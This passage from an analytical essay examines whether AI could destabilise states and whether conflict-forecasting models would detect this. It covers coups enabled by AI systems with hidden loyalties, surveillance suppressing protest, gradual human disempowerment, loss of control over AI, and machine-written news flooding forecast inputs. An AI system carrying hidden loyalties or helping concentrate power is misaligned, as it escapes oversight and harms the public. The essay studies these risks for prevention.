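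People still do the work of soldiers and police, and no AI-enabled coup has been observed, so the argument that AI could enable one rests on reasoning about future systems. That reasoning is strongest for AI systems with hidden loyalties or under a leader's personal control, because either kind of system could be in place long before anyone used it for a coup. Whether the risk becomes urgent depends on how soon armies let machines make decisions about force, and on whether they keep enough people involved to stop an illegal order.

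### Surveillance and protest

AI may also help governments stay in power. Cameras with facial recognition can identify people in a crowd, and software can search their messages and movements for signs that they are organizing. The police can then question or arrest the organizers before a protest grows. Even if the police do nothing, people who know that a camera will identify them have more reason to stay at home. In Kuran's account, surveillance makes it riskier for people to show their real views, so more of them hide those views.

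The best evidence comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of unrest from news reports with data on about three million government purchasing contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. The places with the most cameras were therefore often those that had had the most protests, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and fewer cameras would be misleading.

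To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is outside governments' control. They found that weather favourable to protests led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less, and that the companies that won these contracts later developed more new products, including for commercial customers. If these findings are right, unrest can lead governments to buy AI that suppresses later unrest, and the purchases can help the industry produce better AI.

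This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most claims about AI and political power because it compares many places over several years. Its main weakness is that it measures unrest through news reports. A local government that invests in surveillance may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, so some of the apparent decline in unrest may be a decline in reporting. The study also covers only one country, which has a strong security service and no recent onset of instability. Although it shows that facial recognition can reduce local protests, it doesn't show that the technology can save a government that is about to fall.

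Protest can fall without people becoming more content. If surveillance only makes them hide their anger, the government may be in as much danger as before. But surveillance could also help a government discover what people are angry about, and remove the cause or divide the opposition before a crisis. Beraja and colleagues measured protests and not private opinion, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

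Street surveillance also gives a ruler little protection against rivals inside the government. Plotters who control the cameras can use them to watch the ruler's supporters. Relying heavily on AI surveillance may therefore reduce a government's risk of revolution but increase the danger from its own security chiefs.

### The slow loss of human influence

All these routes could end in a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could also take away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state so gradually that no date would mark the loss. This could happen without a coup or a revolt, and without any AI system trying to seize power.

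They begin with the reasons governments have for treating people well. Elections are the most visible reason, but they believe that governments' need for their people may matter more. Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to run the administration, and soldiers and police to keep order. This need helped persuade many governments to build schools and extend political rights, and it keeps even a dictator from mistreating soldiers' families too badly.

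AI could gradually weaken this dependence. If AI does most of the work, taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, and the government has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. If AI takes over policing and defence, no human officers or soldiers are left to refuse orders. If it drafts and interprets the laws, people may no longer understand them well enough to object. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a government that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind rivals that did not, just as a company that insisted on human staff might lose customers.

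The changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of their money persuading voters and politicians to let them replace more. People might keep voting, and might even become richer, while their votes and spending had less and less influence. In the more extreme version of the argument, they could eventually be unable to afford even food and energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

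Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an example of governments that depend little on their people. These governments can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they often pay less attention to what other people want. The example is evidence of neglect, but not that such states collapse more often, and oil exports added nothing significant to Goldstone and colleagues' model. A government could therefore come to depend much less on its people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without a civil war or coup becoming noticeably more likely.

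*Gradual Disempowerment* has also been criticized for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions scenarios that rely on this assumption, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The objection matters because people who were losing their jobs and influence might revolt, or elect governments that restricted AI, long before they became powerless. An economic crash could also cut off the money for building more AI. The gradual loss of power would then stop or turn into a sudden crisis.

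Such a crisis could occur in Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI gradually damages economic and political institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. That shock might be an ordinary recession or a disputed election, and most people would probably blame it for the collapse.

As of late 2026, there is little evidence that this process has gone far. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and a lasting fall in that share would be one of the clearest signs that the economy needed people less. McCrory's and Georgieva's findings suggest that AI has not yet reduced the demand for labour enough to cause such a fall. They provide much less evidence about how far officials, judges and soldiers have begun to rely on AI for their decisions, and that reliance could grow without anyone losing a job.

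## Would existing methods register an AI shock?

Researchers fitted the existing models to wars, coups and regime changes that had nothing to do with AI. An AI shock could still affect the forecasts if it changed one of the models' inputs, such as the number of protests. Each model's inputs would determine whether its forecasts changed in time and for the right countries.

### Splitting the forecast in two

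A forecast that AI will destabilize a country is partly about technology and partly about politics. Few people know both subjects well, so it helps to estimate the two parts separately. Let *q* be the chance of the shock, *d* the chance of a breakdown if the shock happens, and *n* the chance of a breakdown if it doesn't. Then

total risk = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*n*,

and the part due to the shock is *q*(*d* − *n*).

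The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a fairly stable country over five years.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shock (*q*) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a breakdown after it (*d*) | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Chance of a breakdown without it (*n*) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Total risk | 2.1% | 3.6% | 12% |
| Part due to the shock, in percentage points | 0.1 | 1.6 | 10 |

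Estimates of *q* vary tenfold, and so do estimates of *d* − *n*, the extra danger after a shock, which range from 2 to 20 points. The part due to the shock is the product of the two, so it varies a hundredfold.

That is somewhat too pessimistic, because two independent estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and proportionally symmetrical, the 90% range for the product is about 26-fold. But the errors may not be independent. Someone who underestimates the speed of AI progress will probably put *q* too low, and may also put *d* too low, because a faster shock leaves a government less time to respond.

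Both estimates also have to refer to the same shock. Unemployment of 15% is much more likely than unemployment of 40%, but much less dangerous. A forecaster who multiplied the chance of the milder shock by the danger of the more severe one would get a figure that is far too high. This mistake is easy to make when either shock could be called "mass job loss".

The evidence for the two parts also differs. Scored forecasts of AI progress are relevant to *q*, and they have mostly been too cautious. For *d*, the nearest evidence is the record of banking crises and other economic shocks, which most rich democracies survived.

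### The task force's inputs

The four inputs of the task force's 2010 model are a good place to start, because so much later work has used similar ones.

| Input | What an AI shock would have to do to change it |
|---|---|
| Regime type | Alter how the country chooses its leaders or how openly people compete in politics |
| Infant mortality | Raise infant deaths by a larger proportion than in the world as a whole |
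| Conflict in at least four neighbours | Start wars in bordering countries |
| State-led discrimination | Lead the government to discriminate severely against a minority |

Most of these are late effects. A country could lose a fifth of its jobs without any of them changing.

Goldstone and colleagues' partial list of variables they tested and rejected does not include unemployment, the most direct measure of mass job loss. Growth and inflation added nothing significant to the model, but this is weak evidence about a shock well outside the range of recessions and price rises that countries had between 1955 and 2003.

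A shock that hit every country equally would also cancel out of the calculation, because the model compares each onset only with matched stable countries from the same region and year. A proportional rise in infant mortality everywhere would cancel out too, because the model uses the ratio of each country's rate to the world average. A country with 40 deaths per 1,000 births, when the world average is 30, has a ratio of 1.33. If deaths rise by a tenth everywhere, the figures become 44 and 33, and the ratio is still 1.33.

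Goldstone and colleagues ranked countries by actual risk using a version of the model without the matching. It has terms for regions but not for years, because they found no year in which risk differed significantly after accounting for the other variables. An unusually dangerous year would therefore not change the estimates.

If a shock raised every country's risk by the same proportion, an unchanged ranking of countries would still be correct, but the forecast overall level of risk would be too low. If risk tripled everywhere, for example, the world would have about eight onsets a year instead of two or three. An agency watching the riskiest fifth of countries would still be watching the right ones but would have prepared for far too few crises.

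A real AI shock would probably be uneven, and the model's inputs differ little among the rich countries where AI is spreading fastest. Goldstone and colleagues classed all members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, as full democracies. Most of these states also have low infant mortality and peaceful neighbours. The model would have given Greece nearly the same score with a quarter of its workforce unemployed as in a boom. The 141 past episodes include France in 1958, when the Fourth Republic fell, and the United Kingdom from 1971, because of the conflict in Northern Ireland, but there are too few such cases to build a model of what makes a rich democracy break down.

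The model also responds slowly, because its inputs are annual and it forecasts two years ahead. The forecast for 2028 uses data for 2026, so a shock in 2027 could affect the forecast for 2029 at the earliest. Anyone running the model now would have to update the war data as well as the regime data. The public file on wars, which supplies the neighbourhood variable, also ends in 2018, according to the Center for Systemic Peace's *Data Page*.

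### Newer systems

VIEWS updates its forecasts monthly and uses many more inputs. PRIO (2025), the Oslo institute that helps run the system, lists social conditions and climate among them. *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a PRIO report to one of its funders, also lists employment, but only as a yearly national figure.

VIEWS is most informative about existing wars. The ten countries it expected to have the most battle deaths in 2026 were all already in conflict, with Ukraine (28,300), Palestine and Israel (7,700) and Sudan (4,300) at the top. It correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. PRIO calls this a strong record, but it does not say how many a forecaster would have got right by repeating the previous year's list.

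PRIO also says the forecasts tend to be conservative. The forecast for Ukraine was less than half the 59,600 deaths already recorded in 2025, partly because it allowed for a possible peace. The forecast for Sudan more than doubled in a month as the fighting got worse, so the system can respond quickly once people are being killed. But an AI shock might destabilize a peaceful country for months before anyone is killed.

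More flexible methods do not solve the problem if their data are annual. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares five statistical methods on data for 2000 to 2023 from news, conflict records, economic statistics and democracy ratings. Each observation is still one country in one year. The paper's definition of instability is also broad enough to cover 11% of country-years, six times the task force's base rate.

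Even a regularly refitted model can't learn that a new warning sign matters until the sign has preceded some breakdowns. With two or three onsets a year worldwide, and few or none of them caused by AI at first, that could take many years.

### What fast data could add

Event data would probably be the first input to change. ACLED updates its weekly counts of violence and protest every Monday, according to its *Aggregated data*. POLECAT, a newer system, codes reports from more than a thousand news sources in seven languages. Its database updates hourly and the team posts it weekly, according to the *POLECAT Documentation*. If laid-off workers marched on a capital, protest counts would rise within days.

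They would show much less of what came before the march. An event in POLECAT is an interaction between political or social actors, such as a threat, a protest or an arrest. A company that stops hiring graduates produces no such event, and neither does a general who quietly puts an AI system under one person's control. The protests would also be hard to interpret. Greece and Spain had large protests during their unemployment crises but no instability onset, so in a model trained on such cases, protest in a rich democracy will rightly be a weak sign of collapse.

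News topics cover more of ordinary life and can adapt to new subjects. Mueller and Rauh found that their model absorbed the pandemic into its existing topic on health. In January 2020 the topic's leading words were about doctors and hospitals, and by April they included "virus" and "quarantine". News about AI and jobs would probably enter the topics on industry and the economy in the same way.

This could make the forecasts worse. In Mueller and Rauh's data, economic news was less common before outbreaks and more common in countries that were becoming stable, so the model often associates it with low risk. During an AI-driven slump, newspapers would write mostly about jobs, debts and banks, and the estimated risk might fall as the economy got worse. This is not certain, because the random forest combines many topics, but researchers could check the model's forecasts for countries in deep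 recessions.

AI could also distort the news itself. Programs can now write convincing articles in almost any number, and can rewrite one false report of a clash in hundreds of versions that software may not recognize as duplicates. Topic shares can be distorted even if every article is true. If 100 of the 1,000 articles about a country in one month concern terrorism, and a government adds 1,000 machine-written articles about trade, the share about terrorism falls from 10% to 5% and the share about trade rises. Both changes would tend to lower the estimated risk. Mueller and Rauh use only five news sources, which limits the danger, although the largest translates local broadcasts and social media. A system with a thousand sources covers small countries better but has more places for false reports to enter.

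Surveillance could cause the opposite error. If the police use AI to stop protests before they start, event counts will be low, as they are in a contented country. The models were trained on years in which protests were harder to prevent, so they could underestimate the risk of unrest. A low count is therefore weaker evidence of stability in a country that has recently bought a lot of surveillance technology. The government purchase records that Beraja and colleagues used in China could help forecasters adjust for this.

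Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, reviewed eleven warning systems for the British government. They recommend checking sources against each other and keeping systems closed, so that hostile groups cannot adapt to the warnings. Secrecy would also make it harder to flood a system with misleading text. But outsiders can't score secret forecasts, and some of the best evidence about which methods work comes from published forecasts that others later scored. One compromise would be to publish them after a delay of a year or two.

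### Why the old rankings might still be useful

A risk ranking can show where AI would do the most damage even if AI is not one of its inputs. Goldstone and colleagues' model has no variable for what sets off a crisis, yet the same few inputs distinguished stable countries both from those that had civil wars and from those that lost their democracy without much violence. Goldstone and colleagues suggested that it might be better to think of the model as one of resilience. On this view, a country with a united political elite, little discrimination and peaceful neighbours can survive many kinds of shock, including one caused by AI, while a country whose politics is already a winner-take-all fight cannot.

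In their results, the odds of an onset in a partial democracy with factionalism were about 14 times those in an otherwise identical full democracy. If an AI shock multiplied every country's existing risk by the same factor, the full democracy would have to be about 14 times as likely to have the shock to be in equal danger. The IMF's figures suggest a much smaller difference in exposure, since the share of jobs that AI could affect is only one and a half times as high in advanced economies as it is worldwide. That share only roughly indicates the chance of a shock, but it would have to understate the difference between countries by a very large factor to make the danger equal. Mass job loss would therefore probably leave the ranking of countries by risk unchanged.

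The pandemic offers some evidence that existing methods would register an AI shock. It hit nearly every country at once, and Mueller's later model did not become markedly worse at ranking risk. But this is a single case, and a good ranking does not show that the estimated level of risk was right.

There is reason for doubt, because the figure of 14 comes from data up to 2003 and the task force's model did little better than chance in the decade after 2004. The weaknesses that matter may already have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

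The other reason concerns seizures of power. Rich democracies are safe partly because soldiers and officials refuse illegal orders, as some South Korean commanders did in 2024. If machines replaced those people, AI would remove one of the things keeping the risk small, rather than just multiplying that risk. The countries with the most automated armies might also be those ranked least at risk.

Researchers could test part of this argument with the 2008 financial crisis. They would take a ranking made with data up to 2007, pick out the countries that went on to have banking crises, and see whether political trouble was worst in those ranked as most fragile. If it wasn't, they would have little reason to expect the ranking to work for an AI shock.

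### When a weak warning is worth acting on

Even a poor forecast can justify action if the action is cheap and the disaster expensive. Mueller and Rauh express this as a rule. Let *I* be the cost of a preventive measure, *p* the chance that it works, *V*_D the damage from a conflict and *V*_P the cost of continued peace. If a conflict is otherwise certain, prevention is worthwhile when

*I* < *p*(*V*_D − *V*_P).

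If the conflict has only a probability *r*, the expected benefit shrinks in proportion, so the measure is worthwhile when

*r* > *I* / [*p*(*V*_D − *V*_P)].

In Mueller and Rauh's example, a conflict costs $100 billion, peace costs nothing and a month of prevention costs $1 billion. If prevention works a quarter of the time, the threshold is 1/(0.25 × 100), or 4%. If it works 5% of the time, the threshold is 20%. Mueller and Rauh also searched their forecasts for 2005 to 2020 for the thresholds that would have cost the least overall. These were 4.7% and about 20%, close to those given by the simple rule.

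A government using the more effective measure would have intervened in about 25 countries a month. Only about 16% of the interventions would have come before an outbreak, but prevention would have saved $13 trillion over the whole period. A government using the less effective measure would have intervened in about ten countries a month and saved $1 trillion.

The estimated savings are surely too high. Mueller and Rauh count any conflict death after a quiet month as an outbreak, and put the cost of each at $100 billion. They cite a World Bank estimate that the Syrian war, one of the worst of the century, had cost $226 billion in lost output by the end of 2016. The rule is still sound, but if the average outbreak costs $10 billion, the threshold for the more effective measure rises from 4% to 40%, and few warnings about peaceful countries would reach it.

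Applying it to the invented country above shows which measures depend on a good forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a breakdown would cost $100 billion and that the government can choose between two measures costing $100 million each. The first prevents a tenth of the breakdowns that an AI shock would cause, but none with other causes. The second prevents a tenth of all breakdowns.

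| Expected benefit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure against AI shocks only | $10 million | $160 million | $1 billion |
| Measure against any breakdown | $210 million | $360 million | $1.2 billion |

The measure against AI shocks is a bad investment on the low estimate and a very good one on the high estimate, so the government would need to know which is closer to the truth. The general measure is worth its cost on all three estimates, and would still be barely worth it on the low one if it prevented only a twentieth of breakdowns. A government that does not trust any forecast of AI shocks therefore has good reason to start with general measures and very cheap specific ones. At $5 million, the measure against AI shocks would also be worth its cost on every estimate.

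The largest unknown is *p*. Mueller and Rauh note that there are few good estimates of the cost and effectiveness of prevention, mainly because nobody measures prevention outside countries with a history of conflict. For AI shocks, there is nothing to measure yet. Their framework also treats each decision in isolation, but a government that can act again next month has less need to act on a doubtful warning today.

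A false alarm can do more than waste money. A government that responded to a warning of AI-driven unrest with emergency powers and more surveillance could make a seizure of power easier. Sweijs and Teer also warn that early action can make a humanitarian disaster worse. Governments therefore need more than a probability to choose a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case, in which people lose control of AI systems, should make the problem a national security priority. By Mueller and Rauh's rule, a 5% chance would easily justify monitoring and planning, but whether it justified drastic action would depend on the action's expense, the harm it did and how well it worked.

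### Triggers, scenarios and resilience

Several organizations have proposed ways to prepare that rely less on a single probability. One is to agree in advance on what to watch and what to do when it changes. In the process that Sweijs and Teer describe, analysts issue a short warning as soon as an indicator passes a set threshold. Someone the decision-makers trust delivers the warning, and the decision-makers choose from a list of possible responses. This process would have helped with the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia, which officials ignored partly because it came with no options.

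In April 2026 OpenAI proposed that unemployment payments and wage insurance rise automatically when measures of job displacement by AI pass preset levels, then fall again as conditions improve (The Next Web, 2026). By June the company had received more than 400 responses to its wider set of ideas, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

An automatic trigger needs no forecast, and it works even if parliament is deadlocked, which often happens after a financial crisis. But displacement by AI is hard to measure. Employers seldom give a single reason for cutting jobs, and statistics by occupation miss graduates who have never worked. A trigger based on total unemployment would be easier to run and would help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, though it would also pay out in ordinary recessions.

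Conflict forecasts may soon trigger insurance payouts. PRIO is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on an index of conflict risk for parametric insurance, which pays out when an index reaches an agreed value, without waiting for a damage assessment. Food aid could then arrive before a crisis peaks. A false alarm would cost money, so both organizations have a strong reason to find out how often the index is wrong.

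Detecting a seizure of power would take more than a single number. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs they would expect to see before an attack and then look for them. The institute distinguishes indicators, meaning behaviour that would in theory signal a loss of control over AI, from indications, meaning documented cases of that behaviour. A similar list for coups might include a leader taking personal control of military AI, or a company refusing to let outsiders inspect a model it had sold to the police. Agreeing on such a list early matters, because after an alarming event people will disagree about whether it was a warning sign.

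Scenario exercises are useful when nobody can give a sensible probability. Officials work through an imagined crisis, such as two weeks without electronic payments, and discover which plans fail. In 1988 US analysts listed every kind of upheaval that was about to occur in Eastern Europe but wrongly concluded that the Soviet empire would hold, so a list of possibilities can be better than the judgement attached to it. These exercises are limited to what people can imagine. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), a report by an American think tank, recommends using AI to work out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in places that intelligence agencies normally neglect. That could help in the first hours, when there are few experts to ask, but there is no scored record yet of how good such scenarios are.

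General resilience means making a breakdown less likely whatever the cause. Goldstone and colleagues were hopeful about this because governments can sometimes change political institutions, while they can do little in the short term about income or mountainous terrain. But they warned that countries often pass through partial democracy on the way to full democracy, so reform can put a country directly into the most dangerous category. They recommended rules that discourage factionalism while politics is opening up. For established democracies, more modest steps are probably safer, such as keeping a way to pay soldiers and pensioners when computers fail.

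### Who still issues warnings

The United States paid for much of the research on forecasting instability, and in 2025 it closed or reduced many of the offices that used such work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, abolished its long-range forecasting unit, the Strategic Futures Group. The unit's main job was to write a report on global trends every four years. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI accuses the unit of pursuing a partisan agenda and says the draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards, but gives no examples. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, officials had used the series for planning for decades, and its loss could make long-term threats harder to anticipate.

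ODNI also reduced its centres for cyber threats and foreign influence and moved their main functions elsewhere in the organization. It told its research agency to concentrate on near-term problems instead of long-term ideas. That agency had funded EMBERS, which forecast protests in Latin America, and the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Similar experiments on AI shocks now seem less likely to get US government funding.

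The cuts to prevention were deeper. In July 2025 the State Department closed its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had analysed data to anticipate conflicts and atrocities. Staff at the equivalent bureau of USAID, the American aid agency, had been on leave since February. Defense One's *Trump's terror-prevention cuts leave Americans exposed* counts at least five offices closed or reduced that year. Its writer had worked on several of the programmes, so is not a neutral judge of their value, but the closures are not in dispute. The cuts leave fewer people to act on a good warning, which makes it less useful.

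Warnings can also stop for political reasons. FEWS NET, the American famine warning system, was offline for six months in 2025. In August 2026 it had no current reports for Somalia, Afghanistan or Yemen, three countries to which the US government had cut aid. A former aid official suspected that the government did not want the damage recorded. The State Department attributed such changes to needs, priorities, access and cost, and promised to resume the reports in September, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Whatever the motive, the case shows the danger of relying on one government for warnings about the effects of its own decisions. A government-run system that measured unrest caused by the country's leading AI companies would carry the same risk.

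Some American work continues. ODNI (2026) published in March its annual threat assessment, prepared with the National Intelligence Council. But nobody is updating the task force's public data on atrocities, according to Parus Analytics' *Political Instability Task Force Worldwide Atrocities Dataset*.

European researchers now run several of the main public systems. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, though PRIO seldom learns how they use it because the subject is politically sensitive. Users downloaded VIEWS data from a UN platform more than 5,500 times in 2025. The project to extend VIEWS to humanitarian needs has a grant of $700,000 over 30 months, which is tiny compared with the damage from one war. Mueller and colleagues update their news-based forecasts monthly, and the European Union has had its own warning system since 2014.

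Funding for conflict warning is easily cut. Sweijs and Teer describe how Western governments moved money from conflict warning to counter-terrorism after 2001, then cut warning budgets again after the 2008 financial crisis, not long before the Arab uprisings surprised them. A crash in AI investments could lead to similar cuts just as the risk of instability rose.

No public body is known to monitor the risk that AI will destabilize states. The IMF and the Bank of England watch AI's effects on finance, Britain's cyber agency watches its effects on cyberattacks, and economists at the IMF and Anthropic watch its effects on jobs. None of them estimates how much these developments raise the chance of a civil war, a coup or a collapse of government, and the conflict forecasters do not list any measure of AI among their main inputs. VIEWS publishes its code and forecasts, so another team could add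 measures of exposure to AI without building a new system, and record in advance how much they change each country's estimate.
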